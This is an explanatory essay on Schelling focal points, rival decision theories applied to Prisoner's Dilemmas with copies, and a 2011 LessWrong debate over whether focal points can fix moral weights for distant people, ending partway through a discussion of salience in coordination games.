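# Focal points in the choice of a policy: game theory or ethics?

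## Focal points, decision theories and two kinds of game theory

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people trying to match each other's choices pick because it stands out to all of them. The idea comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and the economist Thomas Schelling made it influential with his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). It is also used by people who think an agent should choose as though it were an algorithm whose output other agents may share or predict. Such an agent has some reason to wonder which answer others like it will settle on. In 2011 Will Newsome, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, used this reasoning to say how much distant people should count. Will Sawin objected that this was a question of ethics, where focal points have no place. Their disagreement involves game theory, decision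 theory and moral philosophy, and "should" means something different in each.

Suppose two friends agree to meet at noon in a small town but forget to say where, and neither can reach the other. The town has forty cafés and one clock tower. Although both friends like coffee and neither cares about clocks, they both go to the tower. Each wants to be where the other is, so each tries to guess the other's guess, and any one café is a poor guess because there are thirty-nine others like it.

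Any of the forty-one places would have suited the friends. If both had gone to the same café, neither could have done better by going somewhere else alone. Game theorists call such a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium. This game has forty-one of them, so knowing what the friends want is not enough to predict where they will go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes focal points as actions or outcomes likely to "stand out" to the players, and notes that they matter most in games with many possible strategies or many equilibria, like this one.

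### One dilemma, four decision theories

The friends want the same thing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the players' interests partly conflict. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and the payoffs are these, with your own first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are utilities, so they already include everything a player cares about. Suppose you play against a stranger whose choice has no connection with yours. Defecting gives you 5 instead of 3 if the stranger cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the stranger defects. The same is true for the stranger, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves both of you with 1 when you could have had 3. Mutual cooperation may well stand out to both players as a focal point, but this doesn't help, because each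 does better by defecting.

The other player could be an exact copy of you instead of a stranger. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider two identical deterministic agents who know that they are identical and cannot communicate. Whatever one does, the other does too. Decision theories disagree about whether the agents should take this into account when choosing.

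Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. Your act doesn't affect your copy's, so the theory treats the copy's choice as fixed, with some probability *p* of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, which is larger by 1 + *p* for any *p*. The theory therefore recommends defection, the copy reasons identically, and both end with 1. Soares and Fallenstein object that this calculation gives weight to cases that cannot occur, in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. Many decision theorists still accept the result. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), holds that the rational player defects here, and that cooperators do better because this is another case in which irrationality is rewarded.

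Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the news of having done it would be. If you learn that you cooperated, you learn that your copy did too, and you expect 3. If you learn that you defected, you expect 1, so you cooperate. The copy need not be perfect. If the two choices match with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

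But in standard evidential decision theory, every correlation counts, even those that seem to have nothing to do with choosing. In the best-known imaginary example, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also usually gives them cancer. Taking up smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. So according to the theory, you should abstain, even though abstaining wouldn't help prevent cancer.

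Functional decision theory is meant to recommend cooperating with your copy without also recommending that you abstain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Their analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they must agree, because they compute the same sum. You and your copy likewise compute the same function. If it outputs "cooperate", you each get 3, and if it outputs "defect", you each get 1, so you cooperate. The lesion does not compute your decision, so on this theory you may as well smoke.

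In symbols, the theories differ only in how they imagine an act *a*. Write *V* for the value of the outcome and E for its expected value. The agent picks whichever *a* gives the highest value of:

- E(*V* | Act = *a*), on evidential decision theory;
- E(*V* | do(Act = *a*)), on causal decision theory;
- E(*V* | do(Function = *a*)), on functional decision theory.

The vertical bar in the evidential formula is ordinary conditional probability, the probability you would assign if you learned that you did *a* and revised all your beliefs to fit. The "do" operator sets one variable to *a*, recalculates whatever depends on that variable, and leaves everything else unchanged. Causal decision theory applies the operator to your bodily act, while functional decision theory applies it to the output of the function, which changes your copy's act along with your own.

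To use the last formula, an agent needs a map of what depends on the output of a function, and nobody has a general method for drawing one. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. If a function outputs "cooperate", it does so by mathematical necessity. Imagining that it outputs "defect" therefore means imagining that a mathematical truth is false, and Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematical reasoning anything follows from a falsehood. It is clear what the map should look like for an exact copy, but much less clear for two people who only think somewhat alike.

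Updateless decision theory is the oldest of these non-causal proposals from the LessWrong community. Wei Dai set out its first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where an agent likewise considers the logical consequences of its algorithm's output. Against a copy of itself, the agent again gets 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. The theory differs from the others in how it handles information.

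### Choosing a policy from a logical position

Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks you for $10. On heads, it pays you $100, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $10 on tails. The coin lands tails. Paying now gains you nothing, and *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference entry on the subject, notes that causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing, though both would have favored agreeing to pay before the toss. An updateless agent pays because it evaluates its response by the odds before the toss, when being an agent who pays on tails had an expected value of $45 (half of $100 minus half of $10).

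A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation it might face, and "pay if tails" is part of one. To choose updatelessly, in the full sense, is to find the policy that looks best before taking your own observations into account, and then do what it prescribes for the situation you are in. You still use your observations to identify that situation, and a good policy will usually prescribe different acts for different observations.

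Dai's original version instead took the situation as given and picked the single best act for it by the earlier odds, on the assumption that this would produce the best overall policy. In a comment under *UDT1.01* (2024), the opening post of a series on the theory, Dai repeats his earlier explanation that he had found an apparent counterexample. The assumption can fail when, for example, two copies of one agent are in rooms numbered 1 and 2, each with a red button and a blue one, and win only if they press different colours. If the copy in room 1 considers only its own press, red wins if the other copy presses blue, and blue wins if the other presses red, so it has no reason to prefer either. An agent choosing a policy compares four options: always red, always blue, red in room 1 and blue in room 2, or the reverse. The last two win, and the copies will break the tie between them in the same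 way, such as by alphabetical order, because they run the same algorithm.

Two agents with different designers have no such guarantee. Each may see that there are two winning policies and still pick a different one, and then they are back in the town with forty cafés. This is the opening through which focal points enter the theory of policy choice. (Policies also multiply alarmingly. Two possible acts in each of twenty situations already give more than a million, so the ideal is not something anyone could compute in a realistic case.)

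Whether two agents are copies, or near enough, depends on their logical positions. An agent's logical position is its place among algorithms, given by what it computes and which other algorithms resemble or predict it. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S that receives an input X, containing everything it has seen and remembered, and must return an output Y. Choosing Y fixes the behaviour of every program that runs S on that input. It also fixes the behaviour of any program that runs a different but logically equivalent algorithm, and partly fixes that of a program whose output matches S's only on some inputs. An agent that chooses from its logical position takes all these programs into account. A duplicate of you in another galaxy is very close to you in logical position, and may be much closer than your neighbour.

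It is disputed whether this notion of closeness is well defined. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute different things if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same thing if the foreign convention is reversed. MacAskill argues that, beyond the two physical processes, there is no fact about which algorithm either machine is "really" running. Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, grants in his comments on the essay that this is a big challenge, but thinks we need facts about which computations are happening anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. A player can face an exact copy without settling this question. It matters more to anyone who wants to measure how close other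 people are in logical space, because the measurement may depend on the interpretation.

### Agreements that bind and agreements that do not

Two players in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma might promise each other to cooperate, but each still gains by breaking the promise. A contract that a court will enforce can remove that incentive.

Game theorists divide their subject into two branches, which differ only in whether agreements are binding. Non-cooperative game theory covers games in which each player chooses alone and no outside power enforces agreements. Cooperative game theory covers what groups can achieve, and how they might divide it, when agreements are binding. The names are misleading, because players in a non-cooperative game may end up cooperating, and parties to a cooperative game may be entirely selfish.

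With a binding contract, mutual defection is no longer the expected result, and the players must decide which contract to sign. The obvious one has both cooperate, for 3 each. But they could also agree to toss a coin. If it lands heads, both cooperate, and if it lands tails, the first player defects while the second cooperates. The first player would then get 4 on average and the second 1.5, which is still more than the 1 each would get without a contract. Part of cooperative theory studies how parties might choose among such deals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists focal points, together with gradual learning, under a third approach, separate from cooperative and noncooperative theory. This approach studies how players of limited rationality might arrive at one outcome among several.

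The game against a copy is formally non-cooperative, because no one enforces anything. Yet players who take the correlation between their choices into account get 3 each, as they would have under the obvious contract.

### What "should I cooperate?" can mean

A player who asks this may be asking the strategic question of which choice will best serve their goals, given what the others are likely to do. The friends in the town are asking a question of this kind, and "go to the tower" answers it. A player who knows all the payoffs and probabilities may still wonder whether the copy's matching choice ought to count when calculating the value of each option. This question is about the correct standard of rational choice, and causal decision theorists disagree with other decision theorists about it. A player may instead ask the moral question of whether the goals themselves are any good, such as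 whether it would be wrong to leave the other player with 0, or how much that player's welfare is worth.

The three are easy to confuse because one act can answer all of them. Soares and Fallenstein stress that their agent cares nothing for its opponent, even though cooperating with a copy looks kind. It cooperates because both players will get the same payoff, which is higher if both cooperate. Schwarz suggests keeping causal decision theory and letting the player care about her twin as much as about herself. In the payoffs used here, each player then values an outcome at the total for both: 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when exactly one defects, and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperation is now better whatever the twin does (6 against 5, or 5 against 2), without any theory of correlated choice. Soares and Fallenstein's agent thus differs from a selfish causal decision theorist in its view of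 rationality, while Schwarz's player differs in what she values.

Philosophers have long tried to connect the moral question with the strategic one. Hobbes's sceptic, the "Foole", thinks it reasonable to break a promise once the other side has kept theirs. Gregory Kavka called the effort to refute such people the Reconciliation Project. It requires arguments because self-interest and morality do not obviously coincide.

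The question about rationality also requires distinguishing a criterion of rightness, the standard that makes a choice correct, from a decision procedure, the method an agent follows in making it. MacAskill illustrates this with chess. Checkmate is the standard for having won, but a player who thinks of nothing else will lose to one who follows rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, a utilitarian may think that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being and still advise people to keep their promises without calculating. MacAskill objects that causal and evidential decision theory are criteria for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue that agents who *follow* their theory end up better off, which is a point about procedures. A causal decision theorist can agree that it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates and still maintain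 that each act of defection is the rational choice.

MacAskill presses the point with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note in which she wrote that she had predicted this. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't set an example. Functional decision theory recommends Left, because an agent whose function outputs "Left" almost never finds a bomb there. MacAskill objects that any decision theory ought to recommend the better option when you know exactly what each one will bring.

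Demski replies that, by the odds given in the case, the agent that takes Left does better a trillion trillion times for every time it burns. He says that complaining about the one bad case is like a gambler complaining about a good bet after losing it. He also denies that the distinction between criterion and procedure saves causal decision theory. An agent using causal decision theory to choose a procedure for future problems would in many cases choose functional decision theory, while an agent using functional decision theory would keep it.

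The reply shows that functional decision theory has a coherent standard, namely expected value as judged before the observations come in. But MacAskill was disputing whether that standard is right, and his reason for doubting it is the bomb in plain view. It is also not clear that a criterion must recommend its own use as a procedure; utilitarians have mostly accepted one that doesn't. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) tries to calm the dispute by moving it out of decision theory, and treats the puzzling recommendations as a form of cooperation with one's past self.

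The discussion of Bomb also suggests that a theory of rational choice may not be neutral about values. One participant observes that updateless decision theory, as Dai framed it, works with preferences about the whole history of the world, in which nobody is marked as "me". If the predictor made her prediction by running a simulation that also saw a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the simulation or the person who will burn. Someone who cares only about themselves, whichever of the two they are, has a reason to take Right. Updateless decision theory cannot express that preference directly, and in effect makes an agent care about its copies.

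## The 2011 exchange about where to measure moral weights from

Newsome and Sawin disagreed in the comments under *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism*, a 2011 LessWrong post by multifoliaterose. The post is about arguments in which an enormous stake makes up for a tiny probability. In its main example, someone recommends a project that, according to a rough model, would save a hundred billion billion years of healthy life for a billion dollars. Even if the model has only one chance in 100,000 of being right, the project looks far better than any other charity. This conclusion made multifoliaterose very uncomfortable, partly because similar reasoning might imply that philanthropists should spend everything on promoting or preventing the creation of infinitely many new universes in laboratories.

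Wei Dai replied that infinity is a problem even without the laboratories. If space simply goes on forever, infinitely many sentient beings already exist, and Dai thought we could not care about each of them equally "without running into serious problems". One such problem is that adding up welfare becomes useless. If infinitely many people have lives worth living, the total is infinite, and it is still infinite after you save a thousand of them or let them die. Dai had suggested a remedy some years earlier, which was to give individuals less weight the longer their "address" in the multiverse. (Another commenter listed this among several LessWrong ideas that are difficult to take seriously while keeping one's sanity.)

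### Weighting people by address

An address here is a set of directions, written in 0s and 1s, that picks out one person from everyone who exists. Dai said only that the discount should use "something like" the address's length. A natural way to make this exact is to give each person a weight of 2^−L, where L is the number of bits in their shortest address. This is also the chance of producing that address by tossing a fair coin L times.

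The formula can keep the total finite even for infinitely many people. Suppose no address is the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where each one stops. For example, the addresses 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which never add up to more than 1. Kraft's inequality, a result in information theory, guarantees the same limit for any addresses that meet this condition. So if every life has a value between −100 and +100, the weighted total for infinitely many people also lies between those numbers, and saving one person raises it by a definite amount.

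One commenter thought none of this was necessary. He wrote that egoists need not bother with such "bizarre weirdness", and that utilitarians need not either, because people you cannot affect make no difference to your decisions anyway. That is a good answer for a causal decision theorist, but it is less help to an agent that also counts what its distant copies do, because an infinite universe may contain infinitely many copies, in which case whatever the agent decides happens infinitely often.

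Another commenter, who admitted to being "fuzzy about the whole thing", liked that the proposal gives a reason to discount minds in rocks. With a contrived enough code, you could read the jostling atoms in a rock as the thoughts of a living person, but most of us don't believe that such a person matters. Under the proposal, the address of that mind must include the code, which makes it about as long as a description of the whole mind. But the commenter noticed that somebody may live so far away that locating him takes as many bits as specifying his mind starting from a rock. It is then not obvious that he exists in any sense in which the rock-mind doesn't.

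Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised other difficulties when Dai first made the suggestion. He asked whether the value of his existence was shrinking as the universe expanded and he became harder to locate. Dai answered that everyone else's value was shrinking by the same factor, so no choice between actions would change. Yudkowsky also asked whether he could make himself more valuable by building a large arrow in orbit that pointed at him. Dai called this a more serious problem, but noted that the arrow would also make Yudkowsky's neighbours easier to find, by nearly as much. He said he was sceptical himself that the idea made moral sense, but he remained interested because the sums do not converge unless you discount people by *some* function.

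### "Far away" from what?

Directions have to start somewhere. Suppose that A and B are two people, P and Q are two possible starting points, and the shortest directions have these lengths:

| | From P | From Q |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 10 bits, weight 1/1,024 | 13 bits, weight 1/8,192 |
| Person B | 13 bits, weight 1/8,192 | 10 bits, weight 1/1,024 |

A counts eight times as much as B when the weights are measured from P, but only one eighth as much when they are measured from Q. Suppose you have one dose of a medicine that would give A one more year of life or B five. You should give it to A if you measure from P (8 against 5) and to B if you measure from Q (40 against 1), even though nothing about A or B has changed.

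Information theorists usually answer that the lengths measured from two starting points differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because a description from one can always begin with directions to the other. That is good enough for many mathematical purposes, but the fixed number may be large. If it is 20, moving the starting point can change a person's weight by a factor of about a million.

You could measure moral weights from wherever you happen to be. A commenter objected that the theory then becomes "non-updateless and incoherent and falls apart". Suppose you wake up with even odds of being at P or at Q, and someone offers you a deal that gives A one unit of welfare and takes two from B. At P, A's relative weight is 8 and B's is 1. At Q, these weights are reversed, so each person's expected weight is 4.5. The deal is worth 4.5 − 9 = −4.5, and you resolve to refuse it. Then you learn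 that you are at P. The deal is now worth 8 − 2 = 6, and you want to accept. You have learned only your own position, yet the act that now looks best conflicts with the policy that looked best before.

"Incoherent" may be too strong a word for this. Someone who cares most about their own children also has values that depend on who they are, and few people would call that incoherent. The objection does work against agents who have already decided to choose updatelessly, because their preferences don't single out anyone as "me" and therefore don't single out any place as "here".

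The commenter who had said he was unsure suggested that physics might supply the starting point. He recalled a scenario from the cosmologist Max Tegmark in which an infinite space is also a finite bubble expanding from a definite point, with space and time mixed differently in the two descriptions. That point would be an especially easy place to start directions from. He added that he was even less sure about this than about the rest. Someone replied that only some possible physical laws pick out a privileged point.

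His further argument did not depend on Tegmark. Only finitely many addresses are shorter than any given length, so if a scheme gives each place its own address, you can draw a finite bubble outside which every address is at least, say, a thousand bits long. Anyone inside the bubble is closer to the centre of moral concern, whether or not the scheme's designer wanted a centre. The reply was that a universe might be tiled with a repeating pattern. An address could then specify a part of the pattern, and with it the infinitely many places where that part occurs. This avoids the bubble but leaves open whether infinitely many identical people count for more than one.

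Another comment asked what you would do if our universe had a privileged point and you discovered that you were much farther from it than average. Suppose everyone on Earth needed 20 more bits than people in some other region. Choices among people on Earth would not change. But if you had to choose between your planet and theirs, the discovery would mean counting about a million people here as one person there. It is hard to believe that a finding in cosmology could show this.

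### Newsome's logical reference point

Newsome thought the search for a physical starting point was misguided and proposed looking for a logical one. You would describe people as algorithms instead of locating them in space, and their weights would depend on the length of those descriptions. The problem in the table remains, because a description must be in some language. If P and Q are now two languages instead of two places, a mind that takes 10 bits to describe in P may take 13 in Q.

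Newsome would use focal points here, building the descriptions from "axioms you predict others will predict are Schelling points". You look for the axioms that other reasoners would settle on, knowing that they are looking for the ones you would settle on. You can't ask them, since no message will ever reach most of them. But you can examine your own reasoning, and if certain axioms strike you as the obvious place to begin, that is some evidence that they strike similar minds the same way. Newsome described the aim as finding "attractors in agentspace", meaning places among all possible agents to which reasoning tends to lead.

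Like the clock tower, the axioms only have to stand out, and nobody has to show that they are correct. Standing out is all that matters for two friends who want to meet, but it is much less clear why it should matter to someone deciding how much A's life is worth.

Sawin replied that this was "a question of ethics and not game theory", so he didn't see why Schelling points should be involved. Newsome answered that decision theory has a lot in common with cooperative game theory, as Dai had pointed out long before, and that many ethical questions must be "determined/resolved/explored" through acausal cooperation, in which agents who cannot contact each other cooperate by reasoning about each other's decisions.

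Those three verbs express very different claims. No one needs to object to *exploring* an ethical question by thinking about what other agents would do. To *resolve* a dispute through cooperation may mean only that the parties find terms they can accept. If cooperation *determines* the answer, then there was no answer before the agents cooperated. That is a substantial claim in moral philosophy, and Newsome's reply contains no argument for it.

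When pressed, Newsome said he had supposed that "Schelling point" was an established term among people who had attended decision theory workshops, and had mistaken Sawin for one of them. A third participant, apparently Vladimir Nesov, remarked that a group's use of a word didn't explain why Newsome himself had used it. Newsome conceded that his use of the term almost certainly had no more technical meaning behind it, and that someone could fairly accuse him of smuggling in technical connotations along with a naive intuition.

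Nesov then tried to say what the intuition might be. Two agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma may each be able to prove that their decision algorithm is equivalent to the same third algorithm, and can then cooperate for the same reason that exact copies do. He suggested regarding this common algorithm as a kind of focal point that both agents want to reach.

This is clearer than anything Newsome had said, but it concerns a different problem. The two agents already know what they want, since the payoffs are part of the game, and they find a common way of deciding. Newsome needed a way to determine what agents should want. The resemblance to a clock tower is also loose. The friends choose the tower because it stands out among forty-one equally good places, but the agents in Nesov's example *prove* that they are equivalent to each other, which leaves no tie to break.

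Newsome had slightly different agents in mind. He imagined two programs that both derive from an unknown creator, or from one of a class of possible creators, and that care about being faithful to it. They would be like two sisters who never met, each trying to work out what their mother would have wanted. He granted that there might be several focal points, and that it might be tricky to predict which one the others would reach. The sisters have a reason to look for the same answer, but it comes from the fact that both care about their mother's wishes.

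### Players, options and payoffs

Sawin's objection is easier to judge if you write down who is choosing, what they can choose, and what they get. Let the players be you and a stranger. You care about A and B in the ratio 8 to 1, and the stranger cares about them in the ratio 1 to 8. Each of you has one unit of help to give, and gives it to whoever weighs more from the starting point you adopt, which is A from P and B from Q. The payoffs below are the total help that A and B receive, as each player values it, with your own first:

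| | Stranger uses P | Stranger uses Q |
|---|---|---|
| You use P | 16, 2 | 9, 9 |
| You use Q | 9, 9 | 2, 16 |

Whatever the stranger does, your payoff is 7 higher if you use P. Whatever you do, the stranger's is 7 higher with Q. So you use different starting points, and neither of you would gain by switching to match the other. The two payoffs in every cell add up to 18, so one player can gain only what the other loses, and a focal point has no role in such a game. If the stranger had shared your values, you would both have used P, but only because each of you preferred it regardless of what the other did.

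Dai has sometimes treated weights as an agent's own values. *Shock Level 5*, a LessWrong post about the possibility that everything that can happen does happen somewhere, raises the worry that our choices would then change nothing, since near-identical copies of us make all the choices we don't. It mentions Dai's suggested way out, which is that all possible worlds are real and a world's probability expresses how much you care about it. If the weight of a distant person likewise measures how much you care, then your weight isn't wrong just because it differs from somebody else's, and Sawin is right.

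You could change the game by assuming that people like to agree, so each player gets a bonus for using the same starting point as the other. You would then switch from P to the stranger's Q if the bonus were worth more than 7 to you. But you would switch only because you valued agreement, and valuing it that much is itself an ethical position.

Things are different if the players have to act together. Suppose that a single unit of help is useless, because it takes two to build a clinic, and the clinic can stand in A's town or in B's:

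| | Stranger uses P | Stranger uses Q |
|---|---|---|
| You use P | 16, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You use Q | 0, 0 | 2, 16 |

Now you would rather match the stranger at Q than stay at P alone, and the stranger would rather match you at P than stay at Q alone. There are two equilibria, so anything that made one stand out would help you both choose the same one. Newsome's reasoning applies to this game. If agents who value distant people differently must share one policy or get nothing, they have a reason to care which starting point the others will pick.

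But their agreement may be a compromise. You and the stranger might toss a coin to decide where the clinic goes, which is worth 9 to each of you on average. In effect you would be giving A and B equal weight, though neither of you values them equally. If the stranger later dropped out and left you enough money to build a clinic alone, you would build it in A's town, because you had favored A over B by 8 to 1 all along.

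Another discussion in the same thread, about how one person should act when torn between two utility functions, suggests that a compromise can become hard to distinguish from a value. A commenter pointed out that dividing your resources between the functions can be wasteful, since you might buy an Xbox to satisfy the first and throw it away to satisfy the second. The same commenter argued that the two sides should do all their bargaining at the start and settle on a fixed weighted sum of both functions, which would then govern every later choice. If you and the stranger made an irrevocable pact like this, with half the weight on each function, A and B would count 4.5 each forever. An observer who arrived later could not tell your pact from a sincere belief that A and B matter equally. But unlike someone with that belief, you and the stranger would have negotiated your weights, and might have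 grounds to regret it. In the same discussion, someone asked whether you should keep to the original coefficients if you had negotiated them without fully understanding which outcomes were possible.

Newsome may also have meant that convergence is evidence about ethics. If many careful reasoners independently arrived at the same starting point, that might suggest they had noticed something true. But focal reasoners aren't independent, because each is trying to predict the others. They may all arrive at an answer that none of them would have given on its merits, like the friends at the clock tower. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* deliberately turns moral judgement into a coordination game, but then the payoff for matching comes from the rules of the game.

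### Adopting new preferences to win at Prisoner's Dilemmas

Later in the thread a commenter, apparently Sawin again, stated Newsome's idea more precisely and raised a second objection. If agents who share an algorithm can cooperate in Prisoner's Dilemmas, sharing one with as many agents as possible is enormously useful, so it may be worth resembling others even in ways unrelated to games. But he thought it "a bit over-the-top" to extend this to utility functions. Whether a situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what the players want, so changing what you want in order to do well in one should be counterproductive.

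Suppose that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, you change your preferences so that you care about the sum of both payoffs, like Schwarz's player. You will now cooperate whatever the other player does. You always do well by your new values, but you made the change for the sake of your old ones. By your old values, you lose 2 if the other player was going to cooperate anyway (3 instead of 5), and 1 if they were going to defect (0 instead of 1). You gain only if the change itself leads someone who would have defected to cooperate, which raises your payoff from 1 to 3.

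A selfish opponent won't respond like that. Once they know you always cooperate, they can defect and collect 5. It would be better to care about the sum only when you meet someone who does the same, and about your own payoff otherwise. Two agents with these preferences get 3 each, while a selfish opponent gets no more than 1 against either. This gives a selfish opponent a reason to adopt the same preferences, if they can do so and show that they have.

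Economists have studied this possibility in detail. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari published an evolutionary model in which people act on their preferences, and their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. When others can see your preferences, a taste for reciprocity can bring you more material success than pure self-interest, because people treat you differently. The preference then works as a commitment, like a promise you cannot break.

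A simple game of trust shows the mechanism. If you don't trust me, we each get 1. If you do, I can share, which gives us 3 each, or keep everything, which gives me 5 and you 0. If I am selfish, I will keep everything. You can see this coming, so you don't trust me and I get 1. Now suppose I would feel guilty about cheating you, and the guilt would lower my payoff from cheating by more than 2. I would then share, and you can see that I would, so you trust me and I get 3. Being capable of guilt therefore leaves me better off, even by my old selfish standards.

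Guilt benefits the person who feels it only if you can see it. If you can't tell who feels guilt, you will trust people when you think more than a third of them feel it. A person without guilt then gets 5 and a person with it gets 3. If you trust nobody, both get 1, so hidden guilt never leaves a person better off.

So the second objection is too sweeping. An agent's present values may give it good reason to change them, if others can detect the change and will respond to it. This can happen even with moral weights. Suppose you again have the deal that gives A one unit and takes two from B, while the stranger has one that gives B one unit and takes two from A. By your weights of 8 for A and 1 for B, your deal is worth 6 and the stranger's is worth −15. By the stranger's weights, your deal is worth −15 and the stranger's is worth 6. Each of you will accept your own deal whatever the other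 does, so you will both end up at −9, when you would have had 0 if you had both refused.

If you both adopt a third starting point that is equally far from A and B, each deal is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so you both refuse, and each of you is better off by 9 by the weights you began with. A common starting point is therefore worth having here, and if several would serve, it might make sense to pick a focal one. But if you adopt equal weights and the stranger doesn't, you fall from −9 to −15. A binding promise to refuse would have worked just as well, without changing what either of you thinks A and B are worth.

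The agents in Newsome's proposal cannot see each other, so they would have to predict what the agents in Güth and Yaari's model can observe. The stranger would need to work out, without any contact, that you had adopted the new weights, and only for agents who would do the same. An agent that could make and recognise such commitments could apparently commit to *acts* in the same way, without changing its values. That may be why the commenter ended by saying that, if his argument made sense, "we need better decision theories".

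## How a focal point picks out one answer, and whether it gives a reason to follow it

Newsome assumed that reasoners who cannot contact each other may still settle on the same axioms because those axioms stand out. People can certainly manage this with simpler things. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, which first came out in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes some puzzles that he gave to an "unscientific sample" of people, about forty for most of them. They had to match one another's answers without communicating:

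| Puzzle | What people answered |
|---|---|
| Name "heads" or "tails" | 36 heads, 6 tails |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the top left corner |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money, which you receive if you all agree | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Divide $100 into two piles in the same way as your partner | 36 of 41 divided it evenly |
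| Choose a place to meet in New York City | More than half chose Grand Central Station |

Here, an answer is right only if enough other people give it. Two randomly chosen people who did the grid puzzle would have matched at least a third of the time, whereas random ticks would match one time in sixteen.

Schelling suspected that many respondents chose Grand Central because they lived around New Haven, Connecticut. He told Region Focus (2005) that many were students, at a time when most men and women in New England went to separate colleges. Couples often met in New York, and their trains all went to Grand Central. When he asked later students the same question, they almost never chose Grand Central.

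A focal point need not be anyone's favourite. People asked to pick any number tend to choose ones like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1, but those who have to match each other mostly choose 1. Schelling's explanation is that there are too many favourites to choose between, but only one smallest positive number. In one of his map puzzles, players who had to find each other saw a single house and many crossroads. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who went to crossroads each chose a different one. Players seem to look for a description that fits just one option, and the descriptions they think of depend on what they know.

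One of Schelling's examples resembles Newsome's case of the distant reasoners. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison considered where on the radio dial to listen for other civilisations. They suggested 1,420 megacycles, the frequency at which hydrogen emits, because every observer in the universe must know it. The sender and the listener may have almost nothing else in common, but both must want to make contact, and each must expect the other to think of hydrogen.

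### Two games that the payoffs do not settle

In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, the economist Robert Sugden retells an example that the philosopher David Gauthier published in 1975. You are travelling from Leicester to London in 1910, and a friend has promised to meet the train that arrives at five past twelve. When it is too late to ask each other, you both realise that two trains arrive then, the Midland Railway's at St Pancras and the Great Central's at Marylebone. Neither of you minds which station you meet at. Meeting is worth 5 to each of you, and missing each other is worth 0. You both know that the Midland is the busier line.

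Swapping the names of the two railways would leave the table of payoffs unchanged. Any argument for the Midland that uses only payoffs is therefore an equally good argument for the Great Central, and a theory that uses only payoffs can support nothing better than tossing a coin. If both travellers do this, they will meet half the time and get an average of 2.5 each. Travellers who think of the busier line can do better.

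Schelling concluded that people *should* use such details, and that it is a mistake to treat this as a quirk. He wrote that a theory of correct play must produce strategies "at least as good as what people can do without them". This makes part of game theory empirical, because you can't deduce from a table of payoffs that English travellers in 1910 will think of the Midland first.

In Hi-Lo, a game that the philosopher David Hodgson discussed in 1967, the payoffs do differ:

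| | Other chooses high | Other chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| You choose high | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| You choose low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost everyone sees that both players should choose high, but it is hard to say why. If the other player chooses high with probability *p*, then high is worth 2*p* to you and low is worth 1 − *p*, so you should choose high if *p* is more than 1/3. To find *p*, you need to predict what the other player will do. They are rational too, and will choose high if they think the chance that *you* will is more than 1/3. So predicting their choice requires knowing yours, which is what you were trying to work out. If each of you were certain that the other would choose low, you would both choose low, and each choice would be the best response to what you expected. Both choosing low is therefore an equilibrium, just as both choosing high is.

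You might try to avoid this problem by assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose high or low. High then has an expected payoff of 1 and low 0.5, so you choose high. But if the other player reasons the same way, they will certainly choose high, which gives you reason to reject the assumption that led you to the obvious answer.

Hodgson's players were utilitarians who both wanted whatever was best overall, and they still had trouble coordinating. So people can have a coordination problem even when they are unselfish and agree completely about ethics.

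### Expecting others to choose what stands out

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis suggested that people may choose a salient option (one that stands out) when they have no better reason for choosing anything. Even a slight tendency to do this is enough to settle your choice in the railway game. If you think there is a 51 per cent chance that your friend will go to St Pancras, you should take the Midland. Your friend need not have the tendency. It is enough for them to think that you have it, or that you think they do.

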